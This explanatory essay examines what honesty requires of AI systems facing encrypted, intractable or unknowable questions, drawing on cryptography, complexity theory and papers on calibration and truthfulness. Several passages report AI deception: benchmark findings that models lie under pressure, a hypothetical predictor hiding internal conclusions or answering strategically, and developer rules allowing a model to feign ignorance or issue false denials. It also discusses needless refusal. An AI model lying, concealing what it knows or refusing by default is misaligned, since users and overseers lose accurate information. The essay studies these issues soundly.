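# How an Honest AI Should Answer Questions That Are Intractable or Unknowable

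## What makes a question impossible to answer, and for whom?

An out-of-reach question is a well-formed question whose answer an AI system cannot obtain with the evidence, time and computing power available to it. A language model, the kind of system that generates text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can still produce a fluent reply to such a question. An honest reply depends a good deal on why the system cannot obtain the answer, and three example questions show how different the reasons can be.

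Suppose someone pastes in a block of strongly encrypted text and asks for the original message. The answer is hidden, meaning that someone presumably knows it, in this case the sender, but it is concealed from anyone without the right secret. Finding the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is intractable, meaning that it is possible in principle but takes more computation than anyone can supply. The definition of pi fixes the digit, and a competent programmer could write a program that would eventually print it, but every known method takes at least something like 10^100 steps, and the observable universe holds only about 10^80 atoms. A third kind of question is what the youngest potter in the Sumerian city of Ur ate on the day of the summer solstice in 2000 BC. The answer is underdetermined, meaning that all the available evidence fits two or more incompatible answers. The potter ate something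 or went hungry, and left no record of it. Barley bread, fish and dates all fit what archaeologists have dug up, and a faster computer would not rule any of them out.

These kinds can overlap, and encryption is where they overlap most.

### How encryption hides an answer

Encryption uses a key, a string of letters or bits that the people communicating keep secret, to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into scrambled text (the ciphertext). Unscrambling it is quick with the right key. Hashing is related to encryption but needs no key. A hash function uses a public procedure to turn an input of any length, such as a password, into a short string of fixed length, and there is no known practical way to reverse the process. Both usually rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The standard candidate is multiplying two enormous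 prime numbers. A laptop can do this in an instant, but recovering the primes from their product (factoring) can be infeasible even for a data centre. The security of RSA, an encryption method from 1977 that is still in use, depends on the assumption that factoring is very hard (Recht, 2026, *Cryptopocalypse*).

One cipher needs no such assumption. To use a one-time pad, the sender takes a random key as long as the message and adds the two together letter by letter, counting A as 0 and Z as 25 and starting again from 0 after 25. Take the ciphertext KBT. Under the key MXB it decrypts to YES. Under the key XBV it decrypts to NAY. For every three-letter message there is exactly one key, out of 26³ = 17,576, that would have produced KBT, and all the keys were equally likely. So for a message m of n letters and any ciphertext c of the same length,

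P(c | m) = 1/26ⁿ, whatever m is, and therefore P(m | c) = P(m).

The second equation follows from the first by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. It means that seeing the ciphertext should not change anyone's beliefs about the message, except by revealing its length. Claude Shannon proved this in 1949. Unlimited computing power would not help an eavesdropper, provided that the key is truly random, at least as long as the message, secret, and never reused. A message encrypted with a one-time pad is therefore both hidden and underdetermined.

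Pads as long as the message are inconvenient to share, so everyday encryption uses a short key, commonly 128 or 256 bits, for any amount of text. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and for a few lines of English, normally only one of them turns the ciphertext into anything sensible. The ciphertext therefore determines the message, unlike ciphertext made with a pad, but finding the message is intractable for an eavesdropper. Trying every key is only the most obvious attack, and nobody has proved that there is no faster one.

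The missing proof is related to whether P equals NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only as some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution that fast. Finding a schedule, a route or a proof can be hard even though checking one is quick (Maier, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, 2026). A private key is likewise slow to find but quick to test. If P equaled NP and someone had an efficient enough algorithm, attackers could recover private keys from public ones (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026).

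Most researchers think that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971. In November 2026 AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow still judged that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine" (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent, up from 95 before the new result (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). A proof that P ≠ NP would not guarantee that any particular cipher is secure. It would show only that some problems in NP have some hard instances, whereas a cipher must be hard to break for nearly every message and key.

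### Hard problems with easy instances

The gap between "some instances" and "this instance" matters well beyond cryptography, because complexity theory mostly classifies problems, while people ask about instances.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The prototype, as Fortnow describes it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is 3-SAT. The input is a logical formula whose clauses each offer three alternatives (such as "x or not-y or z"), and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. No known method handles all such formulas quickly, but some formulas are easy. If every clause contains plain x, setting x to true satisfies them all, even if there are a million. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip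 through a set of towns, is also NP-hard, but with four towns there are only three trips to compare.

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no procedure, however long it runs, gives the right answer on every input. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a perfect halting-checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the checker predicts a stop and stopping if it predicts a loop. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no perfect checker can exist. It is still easy to tell that some programs will stop, such as one whose only instruction is to print "hello".

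An AI can't conclude that a question is out of reach just because it belongs to an NP-hard or undecidable problem. Some hidden answers are also easy to find. If someone hashes a four-digit PIN with an ordinary fast hash function, a computer can find the PIN by hashing all 10,000 possibilities and looking for the match, without reversing the hash function.

A new theorem about the class can also leave the instances as hard as they were. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) states the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) as the claim that the worst-case time for solving such logical formulas is exponential. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that is faster for sufficiently large formulas. Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the version of the algorithm that attains the refutation's best bound amounts to exhaustive search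 on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers any formula that fits in any computer's memory.

### Questions that only look out of reach

Apart from secrecy, limited computing power and lost evidence, the most common reason a language model cannot answer a question is that the fixed body of text it learned from has gaps or is out of date. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained before 2023, which may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team the footballer Lionel Messi plays for. His move to Miami was widely reported, and a search tool or a sentence of context from the user would supply the answer.

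Other questions have no answer because they assume something untrue. "What is the last decimal digit of pi?" assumes that pi's decimals end. They don't, so the last digit, unlike the 10^100th, does not exist. The useful reply corrects the assumption. It is not always this easy to tell whether an answer is out of reach or doesn't exist. Good ciphertext looks like random characters, so if a user pastes in some text and asks what the message says, an AI may be unable to tell from the text alone whether it contains a message or really is random.

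Vague questions have the opposite problem, because they have too many acceptable answers. "When did the Olympic Games begin?" might mean the ancient games (776 BC, by tradition) or the modern ones (1896). Yang and colleagues distinguish this kind of ambiguity from requests that are open-ended by design, such as asking for a joke, where varied replies don't indicate ignorance. They also note that a model can word the same answer in many ways, so different sentences about the capital of Rwanda may all give the answer "Kigali".

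Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose a way to measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from vagueness. They start from entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and subtract the entropy expected to remain once the user has clarified the question:

uncertainty due to ambiguity = H(answer) − H(answer, given the clarification).

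If a model splits its probability evenly between 776 BC and 1896 for the date of the first Olympics, the entropy is one bit. Once the user says "the modern ones", the entropy drops to zero, so the whole bit came from ambiguity. Clarifying the question about the potter's meal would remove almost no entropy, since the question is already clear. In principle, the same subtraction can measure how much uncertainty a search result or a decryption key would remove. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also describe work by Park and colleagues on robots run by language models, in which the system asked the user about unclear but feasible requests and abstained from infeasible ones.

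### Chance and missing knowledge

An older distinction from statistics separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something that one could in principle learn. The two can produce identical forecasts. If a fair coin is compared with a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with no hint as to which, the right probability of heads is 50 per cent for both. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is also 0.25 for both. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) uses a standard identity to split such a variance into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average variance that would remain if one knew the true state of affairs, and the epistemic part is the variance between the forecasts that the possible states would give. The fair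 coin's variance is entirely aleatoric, while the trick coin's is entirely epistemic and would disappear after one look at the coin.

"The true state of affairs" can include more or less detail, and the amount affects whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic. Yang and colleagues treat a fair coin flip as purely aleatoric because, they say, no further information would allow a prediction better than 50 per cent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues observe that somebody who knew the coin's full physical state could do better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. Both are right within their own model of the toss. Haußmann and colleagues similarly point out that a die is random only in a description that ignores the microscopic details. They make an exception for radioactive decay. In standard quantum mechanics, the moment at which an atom decays is random as a matter of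 physical law, and no more detailed description removes the randomness.

Engineers who assess the reliability of structures reached a practical version of this view. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeler sees none. Some machine-learning researchers want to go further, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two labels have led people to conflate several concepts.

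The example questions support that complaint. Nothing about the potter's meal is random any longer, so the uncertainty looks epistemic. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as whatever experiments can reduce, which depends on the apparatus available. No available apparatus would reveal the meal, so by their definition the uncertainty is effectively aleatoric, even though the meal was eaten four thousand years ago. The digit of pi fits neither label well, because it involves no chance and no missing evidence. It is uncertain only because the calculation hasn't been done, which is called logical uncertainty.

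### Unanswerable for whom?

Whether a question can be answered depends on who is trying to answer it and what records and tools they have. The recipient of the encrypted message has the key and can read it in a fraction of a second. The potter knew what was for dinner. Nobody could work out pi's trillionth digit with pencil and paper, but people have already computed that far, so anyone with the right file can look it up. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to calculate, could factor large numbers efficiently. As Recht points out, RSA encryption is still in use because nobody has built a quantum computer capable of this.

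What an AI system can answer may change from one conversation to the next. A language model with no tools may be unable to compute the hash of a single word reliably, while the same model can do it immediately if it has permission to run code. Without a search tool, the outdated model can't answer the question about Messi's team, though the person asking can look it up on a phone. New methods and new finds can also make a question answerable later. "Nobody can know that" is a claim about every person and every machine, so it takes far more evidence to support than "I can't work that out here," which is about one system with certain tools on a certain day.

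## What does honesty require when the correct answer is out of reach?

Honesty depends on whether a speaker's words match what the speaker thinks or knows, not on whether they are true. Someone who reads the time off a stopped clock and passes it on is honest but wrong. Someone who announces that the 10^100th digit of pi is 7, as if reporting a result, without having calculated anything, has a one-in-ten chance of being right but is dishonest either way. With ordinary questions, testers can use correctness as a rough stand-in for honesty, because a model that keeps giving true answers is at least not lying about them. That rarely works for out-of-reach questions, because usually nobody in the conversation can tell whether an answer is right.

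Philosophers, AI researchers and developers define honesty in several ways, and a version of the encrypted message shows how their definitions differ. A user pastes in a letter that a friend encrypted with a common cipher and a 256-bit key. The letter contains a four-digit PIN that the friend chose at random, and the user asks an AI model what the PIN is. Suppose one model, the keyless model, has only the ciphertext and no belief about the PIN. Another, the informed model, has the decrypted letter in its instructions, where the user can't see it, and doesn't disclose it.

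### Matching words to beliefs

On the simplest account, honest speakers say only what they believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test for language models. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent of causing someone to believe the statement. It treats inaccuracy, which means having a false belief, as a separate failing. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia is inaccurate if it believes this, but lying if it believes the capital is Canberra.

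Whether language models believe anything is disputed, so Ren and colleagues use a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. Each of their 1,500 test items concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 per cent). The researchers first put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press release. They then ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Another language model reads the replies and identifies the answer, if any, that each one gives. The honesty score is the share of items on which the model's statement under pressure does not contradict its belief. The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated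 ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). None of these models is recent, so the scores are of historical interest, but they support the distinction between honesty and correctness by showing that accuracy can increase while honesty decreases.

The MASK definition hardly constrains the keyless model. It counts a statement as a lie only if the statement contradicts the model's belief, and the procedure records "no belief" if the model names a different PIN at each neutral request or admits that it can't tell. The model could therefore invent a PIN for the user without the test counting a lie. The benchmark avoids most such cases by keeping to verifiable facts, so this limits where the definition is useful but isn't a fault in the published scores.

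It could be extended to test the model's claim about how it got the answer. A model that has no belief about the PIN may still have one about whether it decrypted the letter. If it explains, when asked neutrally, that nobody can read such a letter without the key, and then tells the user "I decrypted it and the PIN is 4821", the contradiction is easy to find. When a question is out of reach, the implied source of an answer can be easier to check than the answer itself.

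Under the MASK definition, a model that knows the answer lies only if it makes a false statement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, one of which involves giving the model facts privately and encouraging it to tell the user something else. If the model had been given a different PIN, saying "the PIN is 1111" would be a lie. An evasive answer such as "that's hard to say" wouldn't count as one, because Ren and colleagues record evasion separately and don't measure whether a model withholds true information.

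### Being entitled to assert something

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in the 1990s that one should assert something only if one knows it. This knowledge norm of assertion explains why listeners can respond to a plain statement with "How do you know?", even though the speaker never claimed to know. It also explains why "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" sounds wrong, although both halves could be true.

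Lotteries provide another argument for the knowledge norm. Suppose the organisers of a lottery with a million tickets have held the draw but not announced the result. Someone without inside information shouldn't flatly tell a ticket holder "Your ticket didn't win", however likely that is. Likewise, the keyless model can be 99.99 per cent sure that the PIN isn't 4821, since 9,999 of the 10,000 possible PINs are different, but it doesn't know that, so it shouldn't assert it. It can say that 4821 is very unlikely, that it has no key, and that the cipher has too many keys to try, because it knows these things.

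Matthew Weiner has defended a rival truth norm, under which an assertion is proper as long as it is true. A lucky guess at the PIN would satisfy this norm, even though the speaker couldn't tell that it would. Jennifer Lackey has argued instead that a speaker needs good reason to believe what they assert. Someone who states the time from a stopped clock satisfies her norm if the clock looked reliable. On Williamson's view, that speaker has broken the rule but has a good excuse.

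Lackey's best-known example is a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it because the evidence supports it. The teacher neither believes nor knows that evolution is true, yet Lackey argues that they do nothing wrong by asserting it. If that is right, a language model could have adequate grounds for an assertion even if it has no beliefs in the human sense. The keyless model has no grounds for any particular PIN, so stating one would violate Lackey's norm as clearly as Williamson's. The informed model can stay silent without breaking any of these norms, because they govern only assertions, but if it says "I don't know the PIN", it asserts something false.

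*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, defines honesty and truthfulness separately and proposes a standard that doesn't depend on what a machine believes. It introduces the "negligent falsehood", which is roughly a false statement that an AI system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. Avoiding negligent falsehoods is a stricter requirement than not lying, because sincere belief is no defence. The standard also suits the keyless model, because an evaluator can tell that a blind guess has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being right without knowing the PIN or having a theory of machine belief. A capable model should be able to tell that too. Read literally, the standard doesn't rule out a guess that happens to be correct, since it isn't a falsehood, but a model that habitually guessed would soon violate it.

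The stricter standard requires somebody to decide what likelihood of being false is too high, and what a given system could reasonably have recognised. These are judgments about the system's abilities, so they change as those abilities do. Since the standard concerns false statements, it doesn't by itself require the informed model to volunteer any information.

### Honest probabilities

Honesty can apply to degrees of confidence as well as to statements. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI, whose central component, the Predictor, gives probabilities for statements and has no goals of its own. The paper calls such a system honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Calibrated means that its confidence matches how often it is right. About 70 per cent of the claims it rates at 70 per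 cent are true, so an honest Predictor can still be mistaken. Non-strategic means that its answer depends only on its starting assumptions, the class of models it uses and its data, and not on any preference about the effects of answering.

The design separates three layers:

- P* is the true probability distribution, which nobody knows. It governs what happens in the world and which facts end up in the data.
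- P_n is the ideal posterior, meaning the probabilities that result from taking all n items of data, D_n, fully into account. If P_0 stands for the probabilities before seeing any data, then P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n).
- Q is the trained Predictor, which approximates P_n as well as its computing power allows.

P_n can differ from P* because of missing evidence or bad starting assumptions. Q differs from P_n because computing power is limited. The gap between Q and P_n matters for encryption, because the ideal posterior P_n already includes everything that follows logically from the data, whether or not anyone could work it out.

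| Question | Ideal posterior, P_n | Calibrated Predictor, Q |
|---|---|---|
| PIN in a letter encrypted with a one-time pad | 1/10,000 for each PIN | 1/10,000 for each PIN |
| PIN in a letter encrypted with an everyday cipher | Nearly 1 for the real PIN | About 1/10,000 for each PIN |
| 10^100th decimal digit of pi | 1 for the correct digit | About 1/10 for each digit |
| The potter's meal | Spread over several foods | Roughly the same spread |

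The Predictor assigns a probability to every well-formed statement, so a keyless model that has no belief about the PIN would spread its probabilities very evenly across the possible PINs. Inventing certainty about one PIN would be a calibration error, so the definition catches what the MASK procedure misses. It also separates hearsay from fact. If the friend had written in an email that the PIN was 4821, the training data would record that the friend wrote this, and the Predictor would still have to estimate whether it was true. The designers can likewise record contested moral claims as things people said, without deciding whether they are true.

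A user may want a plain answer instead of a number. Bengio and colleagues describe a classifier that returns True if the probability is close enough to 1, False if it is close enough to 0, and Unknown otherwise. They call a Predictor epistemically cautious if, as training continues, it becomes vanishingly rare for it to be confident where the ideal posterior is not. For a tolerance ρ, a failure is a case where

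Q > 1 − ρ/2 but P_n < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 but P_n > ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it assigns a probability above 95 per cent to a statement that deserves less than 90, or below 5 per cent to one that deserves more than 10.

These thresholds give odd results when there are many possible answers. If a classifier says True above 95 per cent and False below 5, it answers Unknown for each possible digit of pi, to which the Predictor assigns a probability of one in ten. That seems right. But the Predictor gives each possible PIN a probability of one in 10,000, so the classifier answers False. Asked about every PIN in turn, it would reject them all and count as confidently wrong about the real one. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns the share of failures among the questions people typically ask, and here only one answer in 10,000 is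 a failure. Still, a user who wants the PIN would be better served by the full spread of probabilities, or by "I can't tell", than by 10,000 answers of False.

Unknown is different from "noprediction", which means the system has released no answer. Software surrounding the Predictor, never the Predictor itself, produces this output after a check called the guardrail. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm H, both if the system releases its answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, so a system with α = 2 would withhold it.

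"Noprediction" can therefore be a refusal (declining to answer for a reason such as possible harm) rather than an abstention (declining because one doesn't know). Suppose the PIN unlocks a stranger's bank account. A Predictor that somehow identified the PIN would trip the guardrail, but one that gave every PIN the same tiny probability probably wouldn't. Bengio and colleagues also recommend abstaining in safety-critical settings when uncertainty is large, so a user who sees "noprediction" can't tell whether the system lacks the answer or is withholding it. They note that their analysis assumes withholding is the safer option, which isn't true everywhere. For example, a patient may be harmed if a doctor doesn't receive a drug-interaction warning.

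This account has more difficulty with the informed model. Bengio and colleagues accept that a Predictor might hold conclusions in its internal layers that never reach its stated answers, and they say this doesn't violate epistemic caution. By that measure, a Predictor that worked out the PIN internally but still reported one in 10,000 would look the same as one that had no idea. If it gave the low number to influence the user, it would be strategic, but proving that would require evidence about why it gave the number.

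Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues partly address it with a component called the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language. The Predictor must assign probabilities to these statements, and training penalises explanations that are inconsistent or don't support the final answer. This should expose a good deal of reasoning that the system can put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss representations that can't be put into words, and their safety argument doesn't assume that the problem is fully solved.

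### The objection from intractable posteriors

Another objection to Bayesian honesty is that its standard is usually impossible to meet. Working out an exact posterior over a large set of statements takes far too much computation, and real data are finite and sometimes misleading. If an honest answer is one that approximates P_n, but nobody can compute P_n, it is unclear why anyone should trust the approximation or how they would notice a bad one.

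Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy guarantees describe what happens as data and computing power grow, and that a system can allow for its remaining error. If the estimate Q is probably within δ of the ideal probability P_n, then to support the claim that P_n lies between ℓ and h, it is enough for Q to lie between ℓ + δ and h − δ. With δ = 0.05, for example, an estimate of 0.30 supports the claim that the ideal probability is between 0.2 and 0.4. The Explainer can reduce the error by averaging over several sets of intermediate statements, and the system should abstain when the error is still large. The researchers also argue that a shortage of computing power makes a Predictor less accurate but gives it no reward for steering people, so intractability alone is no reason to expect strategic deception.

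The argument about safety is stronger than the one about accuracy. For the real PIN in the encrypted letter, Q is about 0.0001 and P_n is nearly 1. An honest margin of error would have to cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and no realistic amount of further training would shrink it. Bengio and colleagues leave the measurement of this kind of computational uncertainty to future work. (A separate proposal defines honesty in complexity-theoretic terms.)

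The example suggests, though, that a system can satisfy one part of their definition without satisfying another. The keyless Predictor is nowhere near the ideal posterior, but it is non-strategic. It is also calibrated, because over many such letters the PINs to which it gives one chance in 10,000 will be right about that often. A tester can check this without computing any posterior, by encrypting letters whose PINs the tester already knows. When an answer is intractable, a system can meet the standards of being calibrated and non-strategic, but not the standard of being close to P_n.

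### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes "Be honest" as a good value "but not a complete decision procedure". The company gives more detailed instructions in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave. Under the version of 27 October 2025, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake would have serious consequences. The document ranks possible responses from best to worst: a confident correct answer, a hedged correct answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

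This is only a ranking, so it doesn't determine how likely a guess must be to be right before it is worth making. But a guess at the PIN is so unlikely to be right that almost any way of putting numbers on the ranking would favour giving no answer.

Two of the document's examples involve MD5, an old hash function. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may have memorised it and can give it. The model is much less likely to have memorised the hash of "gremlin", and in the approved reply it says it isn't sure and recommends a tool that computes hashes. Giving a wrong hash after the words "I believe" is less misleading than stating it flatly, but it still breaks the rule because the model has no basis for the guess. For the same reason, "I believe the PIN is 4821" would not be an acceptable answer from the keyless model.

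OpenAI also counts excessive caution as a failure. A model that responds to a difficult competition math problem by saying only that it is too hard breaks the rules, while one that describes its failed attempts and admits it couldn't solve the problem has only minor issues. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the model should report what is publicly known, suggest plausible reasons and point out that neither company has confirmed them, rather than say only that everything is speculation.

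The Model Spec tells models to express doubt in everyday phrases such as "I think", and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. Most people probably find these phrases easier to read. But they don't suit the PIN example, where "one chance in ten thousand" is short and informative. They also make calibration harder to test, since "I think" might mean 60 per cent or 90.

Developers' rules differ most from the other accounts on withholding. OpenAI considers deliberately holding back information that would materially change the user's understanding a lie by omission. So by default, the model that knows the PIN shouldn't let the user believe that it can't know it. But OpenAI makes exceptions to protect certain information, including instructions explicitly marked as confidential. If the model can't answer straightforwardly without revealing such information, it should reply as if it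 didn't know it. In these cases, OpenAI prefers a good answer, then a refusal, then a lie by omission, then an outright lie, and last of all revealing the secret.

The exception exists because a refusal can reveal information. Suppose a user asks the informed model "Is it 0000?", "Is it 0001?" and so on. If the model denies each wrong PIN and refuses to comment on the right one, the user learns the PIN after at most 10,000 questions. The model could protect the PIN without lying by refusing every question about it, and OpenAI prefers refusal when it reveals nothing. But if refusing only some questions would reveal the answer, OpenAI's rules permit a false "no". An "I don't know" from a model that follows these rules therefore usually means that it lacks the answer, but occasionally the model is protecting a secret.

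Developers can also create such cases deliberately. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a company instructs a chatbot called Fred to say that it doesn't know whether it is based on GPT-4, and the approved reply is "I'm not sure". OpenAI explains that models should be truthful by default unless an explicit instruction overrides this, and that the Model Spec is a target its models don't yet fully meet. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely the models follow it.

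The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models sets high standards of honesty and leaves less room for pretended ignorance. Under it, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and should share relevant information unless other considerations, such as danger to third parties, outweigh doing so. The constitution also discourages deliberate vagueness, though a model can decline to answer without being vague. An informed model following this approach could keep the PIN secret by saying that it won't discuss the letter's contents, but it would not claim that it was unable to read them.

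## What should an AI say about an answer that is encrypted or too costly to compute?

A model that can't obtain an answer can often still say how likely each possible answer is. The model without the key could say little about the PIN because the friend had chosen it at random, but there is usually more evidence. Suppose a user has offered a friend a job, and they have agreed that the friend will reply either YES or NAY. The friend's earlier emails suggest a 70 per cent chance of YES. The reply arrives as KBT, encrypted with a one-time pad, and the user asks an AI model what it means.

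Since a one-time pad hides everything about a message except its length, the probability of YES after seeing KBT is still 70 per cent, and that is the honest answer. (The equal lengths matter. If the choice had been between YES and NO, anyone could have found the answer by counting letters.)

A standard way of scoring forecasts shows what it costs to exaggerate. Logarithmic loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be right. The loss is zero for someone who was certain and right, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. Its unit is the nat. If the model gives YES a probability of q, its expected loss is

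L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

| Stated probability of YES | Loss if YES | Loss if NAY | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

An answer of 70 per cent gives the lowest expected loss, since the slope of L, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7. An answer of 99 per cent would more than double the expected loss, and 100 per cent would make it infinite. Answering 50 per cent also raises the expected loss, because it ignores what the emails revealed.

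Now suppose the friend instead writes a full page, with the answer in the last line, and encrypts the page using a common cipher and a random 128-bit key. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could try every key until one produced readable English, then give the right word a probability of nearly 100 per cent, for a loss close to zero. But there are 2^128 keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Even if each test took a single operation, an exascale supercomputer could test only 10^18 keys a second, so a full search would take 3.4 × 10^20 seconds. That is about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe.

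Without the key, the model still has only the emails as evidence, so it should still give a probability of 70 per cent, with the same expected loss of 0.61. If it copied the unlimited reasoner's confidence without doing the search, and put 99 per cent on YES, its expected loss would be 1.39. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a definition that covers this situation in 1982. A cipher is semantically secure if having the ciphertext barely helps an efficient algorithm work out anything about the message except its length.

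The estimate of 10^13 years is right only if the key is random and nobody has a faster attack. If the friend's software made the key from a password of eight lowercase letters, there would be only about 2 × 10^11 possible keys, and a computer testing a million a second could try them all in two and a half days. An AI should ask how the friend chose the key before calling the letter unreadable.

### Why ordinary probability theory assumes too much

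Saying 70 per cent about the page-long letter violates ordinary probability theory, even though it seems like common sense. The ciphertext almost completely determines the message, and the theory requires a reasoner to believe everything that follows from its other beliefs, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how strong this assumption is. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because a provable statement follows from any other statement. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating any digits of pi.

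The same goes for any calculation that eventually finishes, such as computing the 10^100th digit of pi. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that probabilities that respect all of arithmetic must give probability one to the output of every program that halts. A bigger computer wouldn't solve the general problem either, because no computable probability distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory (*Embedded Agency*, 2019).

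The usual defence of probability theory has the same problem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people whose beliefs break its rules will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Someone who thinks that rain and no rain are each 60 per cent likely would pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on each, spending $1.20 to get back $1. But a bookmaker who has looked up the 87,653rd digit of pi can also take money without risk from anyone who prices a $1 bet on each possible digit at 10 cents. By this standard, that person is irrational merely for not having looked up the digit.

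The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and suggested weaker rules for reasoners with limited time. In 1967 Leonard Savage asked for a version of probability theory that accounted for the effort of thinking. That year the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rule about implications until the reasoner has proved the implication. Someone who gives φ a probability of 10 per cent would then have done nothing wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rule leaves open which probabilities to use before there is a proof. The relaxed rule alone would let a reasoner give a guess at a distant digit of pi a probability of either 10 or 99 per cent.

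### Logical induction

Their proposal, logical induction, keeps the bookmaker but limits the bookmaker's computing power. It works like a market in mathematical claims that opens once a day. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, outputs more and more theorems.

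Traders look at the prices and then buy or sell. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible winnings have no limit. A loss or win is possible if it would result from some way of labeling the claims true or false that the theorems announced so far haven't ruled out. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

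A market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail, because a trader could buy one share a day and make a sure profit of 50 cents on each share bought after the proof appeared.

For pi, the market could trade an endless series of claims, each stating that a different digit is a 7 and each coming up before that digit can be computed. If the prices stayed around 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares, pay out $1 on about one in ten, and make an average of 5 cents a share. If they stayed around 5 cents, the trader could profit by buying instead. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices converge to 10 cents, provided that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out digits that are more or less likely than average to be a 7. When the slow process computes one of the digits, the price of that claim moves to $1 or zero.

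Prices must also become consistent with logical relationships before anyone knows the answers. For example, the prices of the ten claims about a single digit eventually add up to about $1, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling one of each.

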